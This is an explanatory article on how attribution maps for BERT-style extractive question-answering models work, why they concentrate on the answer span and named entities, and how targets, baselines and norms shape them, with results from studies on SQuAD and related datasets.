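# Why attribution maps for extractive question answering highlight the answer span and named entities, and how to test them

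## How a BERT-style model picks an answer and what an attribution map claims about it

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question by selecting a continuous stretch of a given passage, called the answer span. A system for this task outputs the span's start and end positions. Since 2018, many such systems have followed the design of BERT, a language model from Google. An attribution map shows one prediction by such a system, with each input word coloured according to a score for how much it contributed. On extractive questions, the colour often falls on the answer span or on other names and numbers, while the words that connect the question to the answer stay pale. The model may not have used those words, or the method behind the map may score them too low, and the map looks the same in both cases.

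### A question with four possible places

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) uses a short example to compare several attribution maps, including one from its own method, differentiable masking. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage has two sentences. The first is about the Panthers, who "used the San Jose State practice facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott". The second is "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott."

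All four places are candidates because any of them could answer a "where" question. To pick the right one, Stanford University, a reader has to combine "practice" and "Broncos", since "practice" also appears in the Panthers' sentence, next to San Jose State, and the Broncos also stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. A system could still get this question right with a shortcut, such as taking the first place name after the word "Broncos", and we can't tell from a correct answer whether it did.

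The example comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the shortest segment that answered each question. The dataset contains 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Names, dates and other numbers make up just over half of the answers in the development set, and common noun phrases such as "property damage" make up nearly a third. A later version, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021).

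Most SQuAD questions match a single sentence of the passage. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) objected to this and collected 112,779 questions for *HotpotQA*, each meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer a bridge question such as "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the system has to find Thom Yorke before it can look for his birthday. Comparison questions compare two entities, and some have yes or no answers. In one of the two standard settings, the system receives the two necessary paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors. Crowdworkers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called "supporting facts", which later researchers could use as a human standard for explanations.

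In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) trimmed HotpotQA to fit BERT. They dropped the yes/no questions, which need more than span selection, and cut the distracting text by a factor of 2.7, because the passages averaged 900 words and BERT accepts at most 512 tokens.

### From tokens to a span

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) join the question and the passage into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special classification token goes at the front and a separator token goes between the two texts. Each token becomes a vector called an embedding. This is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks it as question or passage. Each embedding has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,024 in the larger one.

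These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. The layers come from the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is self-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position, and these form the rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of the query at "Stanford" with the key at "practiced", divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, measures how well the two match. The softmax turns the scores for "Stanford" into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at "Stanford" is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Each position in BERT can draw on positions both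 before and after it, so information from "Broncos" in the question can reach "Stanford" in the passage within a single layer. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Both operations have a residual connection, meaning the layer adds each operation's output to its input and rescales the sum. Vaswani and colleagues write this as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), and *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) confirms that BERT keeps the same order. So after a layer, the vector at "Stanford" contains its previous vector plus whatever attention brought in from elsewhere.

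After the last layer, position i holds a final vector T<sub>i</sub>. To turn BERT into a question-answering model, Devlin and colleagues add only two new vectors of the same length, a start vector S and an end vector E. The start score of a position is the dot product S·T<sub>i</sub>, and a softmax over the passage converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

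The end works the same way, with E in place of S. A span from i to j has the score S·T<sub>i</sub> + E·T<sub>j</sub>, and the model predicts the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Training adjusts the whole network to raise the log-probability of the correct start and end. For SQuAD 2.0, the classification token represents "no answer", and the model returns a span only if the best span's score exceeds the no-answer score by a threshold.

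In the Broncos example, the start score should peak at "Stanford" and the end score at "University". The start score of "Stanford" depends directly only on the final vector at "Stanford". The word "practiced" can affect that score only by changing this vector through the attention layers.

### Dividing one number among the words

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats a network as a function F that maps an input x with n features to one number. An attribution is a list of n contributions to that number, one per feature, measured relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of information. The paper compares this to how people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. Drawing a map for BERT requires choosing which number to attribute, which baseline to use, and how to convert the contributions of vector components into scores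 for words.

An attribution map divides one number, called the target, among the input words, and BERT produces many numbers that could serve as the target. For a passage of 100 tokens, it computes 100 start scores and 100 end scores. The start score of "Stanford" and its start probability are both natural targets, but they can give credit to different words. As an invented example, suppose the start score is 7 at "Stanford", 5 at the first word of "San Jose State", and very low elsewhere. The softmax then gives "Stanford" a probability of about 0.88. Now suppose the word "Panthers", which ties San Jose State to the wrong team, lowers the San Jose State score from 5 to 3. The probability of "Stanford" rises to about 0.98, while its score stays at 7. "Panthers" therefore receives credit if the target is the probability, but none if it is the start score.

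Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, is one of the standard ways to do the dividing. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradient, the rate at which the target changes with each feature, at every point on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice the integral is approximated by a sum over steps, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough for most networks. The sum covers the whole line because gradients can vanish where a function saturates. In the paper's example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point assigns no attribution to the input, even though the input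 fully determines the output. A model that is already 99% sure of "Stanford" is nearly saturated in the same way.

The method also has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

If the start probability of "Stanford" is 0.95 with the real input and 0.05 with the baseline, the scores should add up to 0.90. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking this sum and taking more steps if it is off.

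The formula also shows that the scores depend heavily on the baseline. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) used integrated gradients to measure which question words mattered to several question-answering systems. Its baseline was an empty question with the passage left in place. Every passage word is then identical in x and x′, so the factor in front of the integral is zero and the word scores exactly zero, however the model uses it. A map made this way can't highlight "Stanford University", though one whose baseline also blanks out the passage can.

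Researchers disagree on the best blank baseline for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four in use: vectors of zeros, the mask token from BERT's training, the padding token that fills short inputs, and the average embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zeros, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. De Cao and colleagues doubt this choice because they could see no pattern in the integrated-gradients map of the Broncos passage, and they speculate that the zero baseline may be the cause.

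Common advice is to pick a baseline for which the target is near zero. For inputs of 100 tokens, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured an output of 0.07 with the mask token and 1.12 with padding. The advice is harder to apply to a start score, because a start score of zero has no special meaning. Adding the same constant to every position's start score changes neither the probabilities nor the answer.

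Integrated gradients returns a separate value for each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding, and these have to be combined into one value for the map. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) adds them up, which keeps completeness and the sign, so a word can count against the answer. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (2020), which applies integrated gradients to BERT on SQuAD layer by layer, takes the Euclidean norm instead and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the norm is never negative, a word that lowered the score of "Stanford" gets the same colour as one that raised it. A word whose effects cancel out also looks important, since values of +3 and −3 sum to 0 but have a norm of about 4.2.

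*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of text classifiers, tested eight versions of integrated gradients by combining two targets, two baselines and two step counts. If a caption names only the method, readers can't tell which version produced the map.

Other methods divide the target differently. The plain gradient, often multiplied by the embedding, measures how the target responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, but it suffers from saturation. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as scores. SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory. It adds the words one at a time and credits each with the change it causes, averaged over the possible orders. In practice, it samples or approximates this average because there are too many orders to compute. Erasure removes or masks words, runs the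 model again, and counts words as irrelevant if removing them makes no difference. Attention weights require no extra computation because the softmax inside each head already produces them. They record how strongly one position draws on another in that head, but don't capture what passes through the residual connections.

Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not each input's share, so it can't settle which of these is right. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs move from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one throughout, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat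 subjective".

The Broncos question has a somewhat similar structure, since "Broncos" and "practiced" identify Stanford University only in combination. A map assigns one number to each word, so it cannot show that two words mattered together.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction.

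Suppose an attribution map of the Broncos passage strongly highlights "Broncos" and "practiced". A person asked to justify the answer would mark the same words because the task requires them, but the model may have found the answer another way. If it simply takes the first place name after "Broncos", the highlight on "practiced" is false, and the map's plausibility makes the shortcut harder to find. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues refuse to judge their own method against human annotations. They want explanations to expose a model's deficiencies, which usually occur where the model does not behave as a person would.

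Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human labels of the right answer cannot be used to judge it either. If the model had answered "Santa Clara Marriott", a faithful map would have to show what led to that mistake, so it should not be compared with a list of good reasons for "Stanford University".

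An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system whose heat-map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking content-word maps and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

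An attribution map can be tested as a set of claims about which words mattered. One test is to erase the words it ranks highest and see whether the answer changes. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes a different standard, that an explanation should describe how the model behaves on realistic edits of the input, partly because masking words in a question often leaves nonsense. Each test is a proxy with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

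Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is than look for a single counterexample. They suggest that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

A highlight can be faithful and still mislead readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) examines systems in which one component selects some words and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. The selection counts as faithful under the usual definition because the second component provably had no other input. In one of the paper's fictional cases, the first component selects only the word "nice" from a long, mixed product review, and the second predicts "positive".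 The first component had in effect already decided the outcome, and the highlight does not show why.

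## Why the answer span collects the attribution, and how much it collects

The start score of "Stanford" depends directly only on the final vector at its own position, so the answer's words start with an advantage over the rest of the passage with any attribution method. The choice of target and baseline can make that advantage much larger.

### The answer's direct path to its own score

The residual connections can carry the embedding of "Stanford" through every layer at its own position, into the vector that determines the start score. "Practiced" can reach that vector only through attention, either directly or through another position that "Stanford" attends to in a later layer.

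*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured how much passes along each route. It split the output of an attention block (attention, residual connection and normalisation together) exactly into a part from the token's own vector and a part from all the other tokens, then compared the lengths of the two parts. On Wikipedia text, the other tokens supplied 18.8% on average in the smaller BERT and 16.2% in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Attention weights alone would give a figure of 97.1% for BERT.

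That 18.8% comes from all the other tokens combined. The Wikipedia inputs averaged 122 tokens, so in one layer a typical token contributes roughly a sixth of one percent to another token's vector, while the receiving token keeps about four-fifths of its own.

These figures are for one layer, but BERT has at least twelve. If each layer kept 81% and the shares simply multiplied, only about 8% of the original "Stanford" would remain after twelve layers. The shares don't simply multiply, because some of what flows back from other positions originally came from "Stanford". Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the feed-forward networks and studied pre-trained models, not ones tuned for question answering. The residual path gives the answer an advantage over any single cue, but that doesn't mean the answer outweighs the whole context.

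Experiments that block attention show how much the model's accuracy depends on the context. In *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on SQuAD with parts of its attention switched off, five times for each setting. They measured exact match, the percentage of questions on which the predicted span is identical to a reference answer.

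When no token could attend to itself, exact match was 80.6%, against 80.7% for the normal model, as expected if the residual connection already carries each token's own vector forward. When passage positions could not attend to the question, exact match fell to 12.8%, and when they could not attend to the passage, it fell to 34.4%. Blocking attention from question positions to the passage lowered exact match by less than one point. Cui and colleagues explain this asymmetry by length, because a passage has many more positions than a question and so loses more when they are blocked. Another reason is that BERT computes its start and end scores at the passage positions, so information from the question has to reach those positions.

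A BERT model that cannot connect the question to the passage is nearly useless for question answering. Yet the words that make this connection may receive only a small share of the total attribution, even when they are indispensable to the answer.

Removal has its own problem, because blanking out the answer also removes the words whose score is being measured. If someone blanks out "practiced" and runs the model again, "Stanford" is still there as a possible answer, and its start score may fall a lot, a little or not at all. If they blank out "Stanford University" instead, the start score at that position will almost certainly collapse, because a blank can't answer a "where" question. It would collapse whether the model had chosen Stanford for a good reason, for a bad one, or because Stanford was the only place in the passage.

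Integrated gradients has the same problem because of its baseline. A baseline of mask tokens, padding or zeros removes the candidate answers along with everything else, so the method divides up the difference in the model's output between a passage with an answer and one without.

### Two candidates and one cue

A small constructed example makes the effect of these choices exact. Let A be the right answer, "Stanford University", and B a rival, "San Jose State". Write a = 1 if the words of A are present and a = 0 if they are blank, and use b in the same way for B and c for a cue such as "practiced". Suppose the model scores the candidates like this:

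$$S_A = 3a + 2ac \qquad\qquad S_B = 3b$$

Each of the two candidates gets 3 points for being a place when the question asks "where". The cue adds 2 points to A, but only if A is present. With everything present, A scores 5 and the other candidate scores 3. Without the cue, both would score 3, so the model prefers A only because of the cue.

Integrated gradients, applied to A's score from an all-zero baseline, raises a, b and c together from 0 to 1. At point α on this path, the score's derivative is 3 + 2α with respect to a and 2α with respect to c. These derivatives average 4 and 1 over the path, so the answer gets an attribution of 4 and the cue gets 1. Three of the answer's four points come from simply being a place, and the fourth is its half of the joint term.

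Strengthening the cue would not reverse the order. If the joint term were k·ac, the answer would get 3 + k/2 and the cue k/2, so the cue would always be 3 points behind. This is because integrated gradients, like the Shapley method, splits a product of two such variables equally between them, and the answer has 3 points of its own. Each cue gets less when a question needs several. Suppose the 2 points require both "Broncos" and "practiced", as they should in this passage. The joint term is then a product of three variables and each gets a third of it, so the answer has about 3.67 and each cue about 0.67.

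Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their method does not address interactions between input features, and an interaction is what makes A the answer here.

A reader probably wants to know why the model chose A over B, and the target that matches this question is the difference between their scores. From the same all-zero baseline, attributing the difference gives 4 to the answer, 1 to the cue and −3 to the rival, which add up to the score difference of 2. The rival now receives a negative attribution, but the cue still gets only 1. Using a softmax over the two candidates as the target produces much the same pattern in smaller numbers.

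The credit moves to the cue if the baseline is changed to keep both candidates and blank out only the cue. The candidates tie at this baseline, and A leads by 2 points at the real input. Only the cue differs between the baseline and the real input, so it gets the full 2 points.

| Target | Baseline | Answer A | Cue | Rival B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | everything blank | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
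| A's score minus B's | everything blank | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Probability of A | everything blank | 0.83 | 0.19 | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| A's score | both candidates kept | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A's score minus B's | both candidates kept | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All five rows describe the same model on the same input and satisfy completeness. The target matters little in the last two rows only because this cue does not change B's score. If the cue worked by lowering B's score, as "Panthers" might, a map of A's score would not show it under either baseline.

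Published work tends to use a target close to the first row. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) defines a word's integrated gradient as its contribution to the change in the answer's logit, the raw score before the softmax, relative to the baseline. This target leaves out the rival. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* also leaves it out, explaining BERT's start and end logits separately on SQuAD.

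Keeping the candidates in the baseline also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide which words are candidates, and the map then gives those words zero by construction, whatever the model does with them. Suppose the model gave Stanford 4 points of its own. A would already lead by 1 at the baseline, the cue would still get 2, and the extra point would appear nowhere on the map. The scores at the baseline should therefore be reported as well. Sundararajan and colleagues would also object that a baseline should convey no signal, so that everything on the map belongs to the input. That rule is sensible for explaining the size of a score, but less useful for explaining a choice between two candidates that both appear in the text. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* provides a precedent for a partial baseline with its empty question.

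The way scores are turned into colours also affects what stands out on the map. The second row of the table has scores of 4, 1 and −3. If the map uses vector norms, it loses the minus sign, and in this one-dimensional case the rival gets a 3. The two candidates then appear brightest, and the cue that separates them appears palest. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign in their own displays, for instance by using red for words that supported a prediction and blue for words that opposed it.

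Norms probably also favour the answer because its embedding feeds the target along the direct path. Many of the embedding's 768 components are therefore likely to raise or lower the score, and the norm counts all of these effects, including those that cancel each other out.

Most software then scales the colours so that the highest score gets the full shade. The cue with 1 point appears at a quarter of the strength of the answer with 4, and where two cues are needed, each appears at less than a fifth. Shading this faint is easy to overlook among a hundred other tinted words. Scaling also hides the absolute sizes of the scores, so 0.04 and 0.01 produce the same map as 4 and 1.

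### The answer's share of the top five words

The strength of the effect in a real BERT has to be measured. *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* studied the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a dataset with longer passages of about 500 words. It used a zero baseline, 50 steps and the Euclidean norm, with the model's prediction of the start and end of the answer as the target. Several of these choices favour the answer in the constructed example.

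For each layer, the study treated everything below as a black box and measured how much the vector entering that layer at each passage position contributed to the prediction. It then took the five highest-scoring words and counted how many were in the answer, how many were question words that also occur in the passage, and how many were within a window of five words around the answer. The table shows the share of words in each category for some of the twelve layers, numbered from 0.

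| Layer | SQuAD: answer | SQuAD: question words | SQuAD: nearby words | DuoRC: answer | DuoRC: question words | DuoRC: nearby words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 35.1% | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 14.7% | 11.6% | 36.3% | 16.2% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 34.3% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 43.9% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| 11 | 34.6% | 12.0% | 13.7% | 44.4% | 6.0% | 33.7% |

A share of 27% is larger than it may seem, because the length of the answer limits its share. A one-word answer can fill only one of the five places, so its share is at most 20%, and a two-word answer can reach at most 40%. By chance, a three-word answer in a 150-word passage would take about 2% of the places.

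The layer 0 row corresponds to an ordinary attribution map, because the vectors entering layer 0 are the word embeddings. In that row, question words are almost as common in the top five as answer words on SQuAD. In the study's example, about Polonia's relegation "because of their disastrous financial situation", the early layers give high scores to "relegated", "because" and "Polonia" as well as to words of the answer. An input-level map of BERT therefore shows some of the connection to the question.

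The study concludes from the trend across layers that BERT first relates the question to the passage and later strengthens the answer. The numbers partly support this, since on SQuAD the share of question words roughly halves from the bottom layer to the top. The claim that nearby words gain in importance fits SQuAD, but on DuoRC their share drops from 27.5% to 15.9% by layer 10 and then jumps to 33.7% in the last layer. The nearby-words category is also a crude proxy for cues because it depends only on distance. In the Broncos sentence it would include the irrelevant word "stayed" along with the relevant "practiced".

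A larger reservation is that a late-layer score at one position includes credit for other words. By the time the vector at "Stanford" enters layer 11, eleven layers have mixed other words into it, perhaps including "practiced". After the last layer, the start score of "Stanford" depends only on that vector, so the answer's share of the credit would be 100% in any model of this design, however much it used the rest of the passage. The architecture alone therefore produces some rise in the answer's share towards the last layers.

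The same caution applies to *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), a student report from a seminar at Saarland University. It applied DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network, to the attention in BERT. It found that attribution was spread widely in the early layers and narrowed to the answer tokens in the final ones.

*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* also compared the layers' score distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence between two SQuAD layers reached 0.72 when only the top two words were kept, but never exceeded 0.26 when those words were removed. The paper describes the remaining scores as almost uniform. If so, a cue that ranks below the top few words gets nearly the same score as a filler word, and adjusting the colour scale won't make the pale cue stand out.

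### Rationales with and without the answer

In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, the same team, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), compared integrated gradients with what people mark. They computed integrated gradients for every passage word, using a zero baseline and 50 steps, and ranked the words by the norm. Then they replaced the words with zeros one by one, starting from the top, until the model gave a wrong answer. The words replaced up to that point were the rationale.

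From this they derived the flip fraction, the proportion of the passage's words that had to be removed before the answer changed. They took a lower value to mean that a model is more explainable. The mean over the whole SQuAD development set was 0.072 for BERT, compared with 0.161 for BiDAF, 0.165 for QANet and 0.215 for DCN, three older question-answering networks.

In passages of 100 to 300 words, a mean fraction of 0.072 comes to about 7 to 22 words, more than a typical SQuAD answer. But the fraction varies widely between passages. The variance for BERT is 0.03, so the standard deviation is about 0.17, more than twice the mean. Since the fraction can't go below zero, there must be many passages where the answer changed after very few removals and some where it changed only after a large part of the text was removed.

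A low flip fraction can also have an uninteresting cause. If the answer's own words rank first, the procedure deletes the answer, the model can no longer give it, and the search stops. Ramnath and colleagues saw this and noted that the result would then be little evidence of how the model reached the answer.

So the researchers collected human rationales for 500 SQuAD questions, split equally among seven question words from "what" to "how". Pairs of annotators marked the passage words they thought most important for arriving at the answer. Their instructions were not to mark only the answer. The annotators then tried to settle their disagreements, and the researchers dropped any question on which they couldn't. Precision is the share of the model's rationale that is also in the human rationale, and recall is the share of the human rationale that is also in the model's. Stop words, such as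 "the" and "of", did not count.

| Model | Precision with answer | Precision without | Recall with answer | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9% | 22.8% | 17.45% | 5.1% |
| BiDAF | 85.8% | 29.4% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
| QANet | 83.1% | 28.3% | 19.6% | 8.2% |
| DCN | 65.1% | 22.7% | 26.9% | 14.4% |

BERT's high precision comes almost entirely from the answer. Outside the answer, people marked fewer than a quarter of the words in BERT's rationales, and the rationales contain about one in twenty of the words that people marked.

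The paper's text puts the drop in precision at "approximately" 10 to 20% for all models, much less than the drops in its table, which are 42 points for DCN, 55 for QANet, 56 for BiDAF and 72 for BERT. The abstract gives precision of about 40 to 80% and recall of 6 to 19%, which match neither half of the table. The text may describe an earlier run of the analysis, but nothing in the paper confirms that. In every version, precision falls when the answer is left out and recall is low, so the direction of the change is safer to rely on than its size.

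In the paper's examples, BERT's rationale doesn't always include the answer. For "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?", the rationale is only the answer, "Nobel Prize", while human annotators also marked the name and "first female recipient". But for "What color pants did the Broncos wear in Super Bowl 50?", the rationale is the cue "pants" and leaves out the answer, "white". This rationale is incomplete, as Ramnath and colleagues say, but removing "pants" was apparently enough to make the model go wrong, so a map that highlighted it would have been informative.

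Low recall is harder to interpret than low precision. The procedure stops at the first wrong answer, so it can't collect all the words a person would list, even when the model used them. And if BERT found the Nobel Prize by a shortcut, without needing "first female recipient", a faithful rationale should omit those words. Comparison with people measures plausibility, so it can show that the answer leaves little attribution for the cues on these maps, but not whether the cues should have received more.

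### Later models and other methods

More recent work finds even higher concentrations on the answer, mostly with a different family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each operation, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, keeping the total unchanged. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) built a version that works on any architecture. On SQuAD 2.0, the top-scoring token was in the answer 93.70% of the time for the large RoBERTa and 95.06% for the large Flan-T5, which generates its answers as text.

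For RoBERTa, the residual path may account for a good part of this. When a network adds two vectors, the rule that Lee and Millan Arias describe divides the score between them in proportion to their size. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the smaller RoBERTa, the vector already at a token is roughly four times as large as what attention brings in from elsewhere. At that ratio, "Stanford" would keep about four-fifths of the score at each such addition as the score passes back through the layers. This is only an estimate, because the two measurements come from different models and use size in slightly different ways.

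Flan-T5 needs another explanation because it generates its answer word by word. It has no start score at a passage position, so the answer in the passage has no residual path to the output, yet attribution maps still highlight it. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extended relevance propagation to attention, measured how often the top-scoring token fell in the answer. It tested ten methods on Flan-T5-XL and Mixtral 8x7b, which also generates its answers, using questions the models had answered correctly. With random scores, the top token was in the answer 3% of the time. With the paper's own method, the rate was 96% on Mixtral and 94% on Flan-T5-XL. With integrated gradients, it was 68% on Mixtral and 10% on Flan-T5-XL.

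In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) traced where a generating model gets the words of its answer. They wrote passages in which the answer had been changed, for instance one that places Seattle's Space Needle in New York, so that a model answering "New York" must have taken it from the passage. Then they ran the model on a corrupted passage and question, copied the activity of selected parts into the normal run, and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, replacing the activity of about ten attention heads was enough to lower the probability of the answer to below 5% on average. At least one of these heads concentrated its attention on the part of the passage that contained the answer.

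So in these models the answer span receives attribution because the model copies from it. The point about removal still applies, since a model can't copy deleted text, but the path along the answer's own position does not carry over.

The results in *AttnLRP* also vary widely by attribution method. For the same Flan-T5-XL model, the token with the highest attribution falls in the answer for 10% of questions with integrated gradients, 60% with gradient times input, and 94% with relevance propagation. We can't tell from such a percentage how much the model itself relied on the answer span.

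Researchers also disagree about what the number measures. *AttnLRP* uses it to test plausibility, on the assumption that the model relies on the answer words alone, which the paper calls "not entirely accurate but sufficient for identifying a trend". Lee and Millan Arias list the same kind of number among their evidence of faithfulness. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, use a related score as their primary metric for ranking relevant tokens. On 350 SQuAD 2.0 questions put to Llama 3.1-8B, they scored each method by how far it ranked the answer tokens above the rest, where 1 is perfect. For each question, they kept the best value over all the words the model generated. Random attributions scored 0.113, AttnLRP 0.565, and their own method 0.601.

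They also ran a removal test on the same questions, and the two measures don't always agree. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, scored 0.315 for ranking the answer tokens, about twice the 0.147 of Attention Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers. Yet Rollout did somewhat better in the removal test. *AttnLRP* reports a larger contrast, though across different models and tasks. An adaptation of GradCAM, a method from image recognition, put its top token in the answer 82% of the time on Mixtral, but it did worse than random scores in the removal test when LLaMa 2-7b classified film reviews.

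*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) takes a small step towards testing for attribution to the cues. Its test joins an irrelevant passage to one that contains the answer, and scores a method higher for concentrating attribution on marked words in the passage with the answer. Two language models mark the answer and essential supporting words, such as units. This is better than marking the answer alone, but a map that put everything on the answer would probably still do well, since the answer is always marked.

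### Whether the map is false, uninformative or misread

People who complain that a map only highlights the answer may mean that it is false, that it is true but uninformative, or that it is true but will mislead others. The evidence for each complaint is different.

Little evidence here supports the general claim that attribution maps are false. The answer's words do contribute to the answer's score, through the residual path in BERT and through copying in models that generate text. In the constructed example, giving 4 points of A's score to the answer and 1 to the cue is correct under the method's rules. When two methods disagree as badly as they do on Flan-T5-XL, at least one is probably wrong about the model, more likely the one that misses the answer.

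One exception is a map that drops the minus sign, which is false if its caption says that the coloured words supported the prediction. Basu and colleagues found another in models that answered from memory and ignored the passage. The attention heads that normally point to the source of an answer still attended strongly to the answer tokens in the passage, so a map drawn from those heads would wrongly suggest that the model took its answer from the text.

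The evidence most strongly supports the criticism that the map is true but uninformative. Anyone who has seen the prediction already knows where the answer is. In the example, B also had three of the four points that A received, so most of the colour on the answer has nothing to do with why A beat B. The BERT rationales of Ramnath and colleagues lose most of their agreement with people once the answer is excluded. This criticism applies more to particular targets and baselines than to BERT, since changing the baseline in the example was enough to give the cue all the credit.

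Only experiments with readers can establish whether people misread these maps, but the maps clearly leave room for it. Someone who sees a pale "practiced" may conclude that the model ignored the word, yet in the example the palest of the three coloured items decided the outcome. Specialists risk a similar mistake when they treat the share of top tokens inside the answer as evidence of faithfulness. A program that coloured in BERT's predicted span without examining the network would score 100% on every question that BERT answered correctly.

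## Why names and numbers are highlighted

Attribution maps also highlight names and numbers outside the answer. On the Broncos passage, "San Jose State" could be highlighted almost as strongly as "Stanford University". The model may have used a shortcut that relies on this name, in which case the map correctly shows the shortcut. San Jose State may instead be a candidate answer that the model compared with Stanford and rejected. Or the name may not have affected the prediction, and the highlighting comes from the attribution method.

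Suppose a model always picks the second university in the passage. San Jose State comes first and Stanford second, so the model would not answer "Stanford University" without "San Jose State", and that name should get a positive score. If a model instead compares the two universities, the same name lowers the probability of Stanford and should get a negative score. A map made with vector norms can give the name the same colour in both models, and even in a model that would give the same answer without it.

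### Matching the answer type

The simplest shortcut uses only the question word. A "when" question calls for a date and a "who" question calls for a person, so if the passage contains a single date, a model can answer a "when" question without using the rest of the question or passage.

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "When did Luther graduate?" In the passage, Luther enters the University of Erfurt in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506. To choose between the dates, a reader has to know that receiving a degree means graduating. Without the sentence about 1501, the word "when" is enough to find 1506.

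A faithful map of a model that uses this shortcut would colour "when" and "1506". A model that also uses "received his master's degree" can have nearly the same map. In the constructed example with two candidates and one cue, the answer received 4 points and the cue 1. If the model relied on type alone, the answer would receive 3 and the cue 0. After scaling, the answer has the full shade in both maps, which differ only by a faint tint on the cue.

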